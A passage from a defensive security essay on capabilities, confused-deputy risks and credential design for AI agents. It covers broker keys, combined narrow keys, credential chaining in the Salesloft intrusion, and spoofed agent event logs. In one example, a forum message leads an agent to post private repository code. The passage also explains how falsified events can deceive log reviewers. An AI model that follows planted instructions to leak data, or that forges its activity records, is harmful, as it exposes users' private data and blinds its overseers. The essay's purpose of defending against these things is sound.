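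His remedy is a capability, a reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for his own output file instead of the file's name. He could not give it a capability for the billing file because he never had one. Rajani, Garg and Rezk prove in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems are fundamentally different from ordinary access control, so a capability is more than a new name for an entry in a list of permissions.

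The company's broker could become a confused deputy, because it has authority to obtain keys for all 200 machines. Suppose machine 17's client requests a key for machine 18. If the broker checks only whether its own key covers machine 18, it will issue the new key, and machine 17 will gain access it should not have. The broker can avoid this by ignoring the machine number in the request and taking the machine's identity from the current key that the client presents. That key then works much like a capability. This control is quite strong, because the broker is ordinary software with one small job.

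Capabilities are less effective for the AI agent itself. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-scanning tools, recommends them because the company expects agents to multiply the programs that outsiders can mislead. But Tymshare's programmers knew which line of the compiler wrote statistics and which wrote the customer's notes, so they could attach the right capability to each. A language model reads its user's request and a stranger's text together, and may choose the wrong capability because of something the stranger wrote.

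Suppose an agent has one capability for reading a private repository and another for posting replies on a public forum. A forum message asks the agent to include some of the private code in its reply, and the agent does. Both capabilities were valid, and the agent used each on the right object. Parkinson and colleagues would forbid this combination. If it is allowed, a person has to check replies before they are posted.

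### Narrow keys that add up

In the forum example, two narrow keys together allowed something that neither allowed alone. An administrator who checks keys one at a time will miss this, and the number of combinations to check grows quickly. An agent with 10 keys has 45 pairs, and one with 20 has 190. Some dangerous combinations need three keys, and 20 keys can form 1,140 groups of three.

Narrow keys also limit damage less when a thief can collect many of them. The 200 agent keys each cover one machine, but a thief with all of them could write false events for the whole company. Salesloft's customers had the same problem, since the attacker took many separate tokens from one store.

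Keys can also lead to further keys. According to Clari/Salesloft, the Salesloft intrusion began in the company's GitHub account, where the attacker used access tokens to look for more secrets. The attacker later obtained customers' tokens, then searched those customers' data for more credentials. Few details are public about how the attacker got from GitHub to Drift's cloud environment, so it is unclear which secret made that possible. Whichever it was, a list of the first token's permissions would have given little idea of what the attacker could eventually reach.

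For each user account or container where an agent runs, the company should list every credential the agent can read, work out what they permit together, and move any that complete a dangerous combination to another account. It should also store keys with different purposes in different places. After its May incident, METR applied a similar separation on a larger scale, splitting its public-facing applications from its internal systems so that a mistake in the applications could not expose internal data.

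This review works well for credentials the company knows about and combinations it has thought of. It can't find a password in an old support case or a stored transcript. It also goes out of date whenever somebody gives the agent a new tool, so the company has to repeat it then, not only once a year.

### False events

The client on machine 17 must be able to write events, so anyone with its key can write false ones. They could report commands that the agent never ran, or send harmless-looking events in place of the real ones. The service would accept these events because the key is valid and they carry the right machine's name. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of an investigation published in August 2026, reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed.

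Separate keys confine the problem to machine 17's records, so reviewers know which ones to distrust once they learn of the leak.

Other common protections are weaker against false events than they appear. Signing an event proves which key sent it, but not that the action took place. An append-only log stops people from altering events after they arrive, whether the events are true or false. If the client numbers its events, the service can spot a gap, but an intruder who controls the client can number false events in sequence.

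Comparing the record with a second one is more useful, provided that the agent's machine can't write to the second. The language model's host keeps its own log of requests, and the code repository its own history of changes. If the host counted 412 requests from machine 17 on a day when the client reported 380, a reviewer should investigate the other 32. The attacker at Cloudflare deleted the job he had used to copy the support cases, but Cloudflare still reconstructed the theft from other logs.

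This method covers only actions that outside services record. If an agent reads a file on machine 17 and sends nothing out, the reviewer has only the client's record of it. If such actions matter, the company has to keep the client's key where the agent cannot read it.
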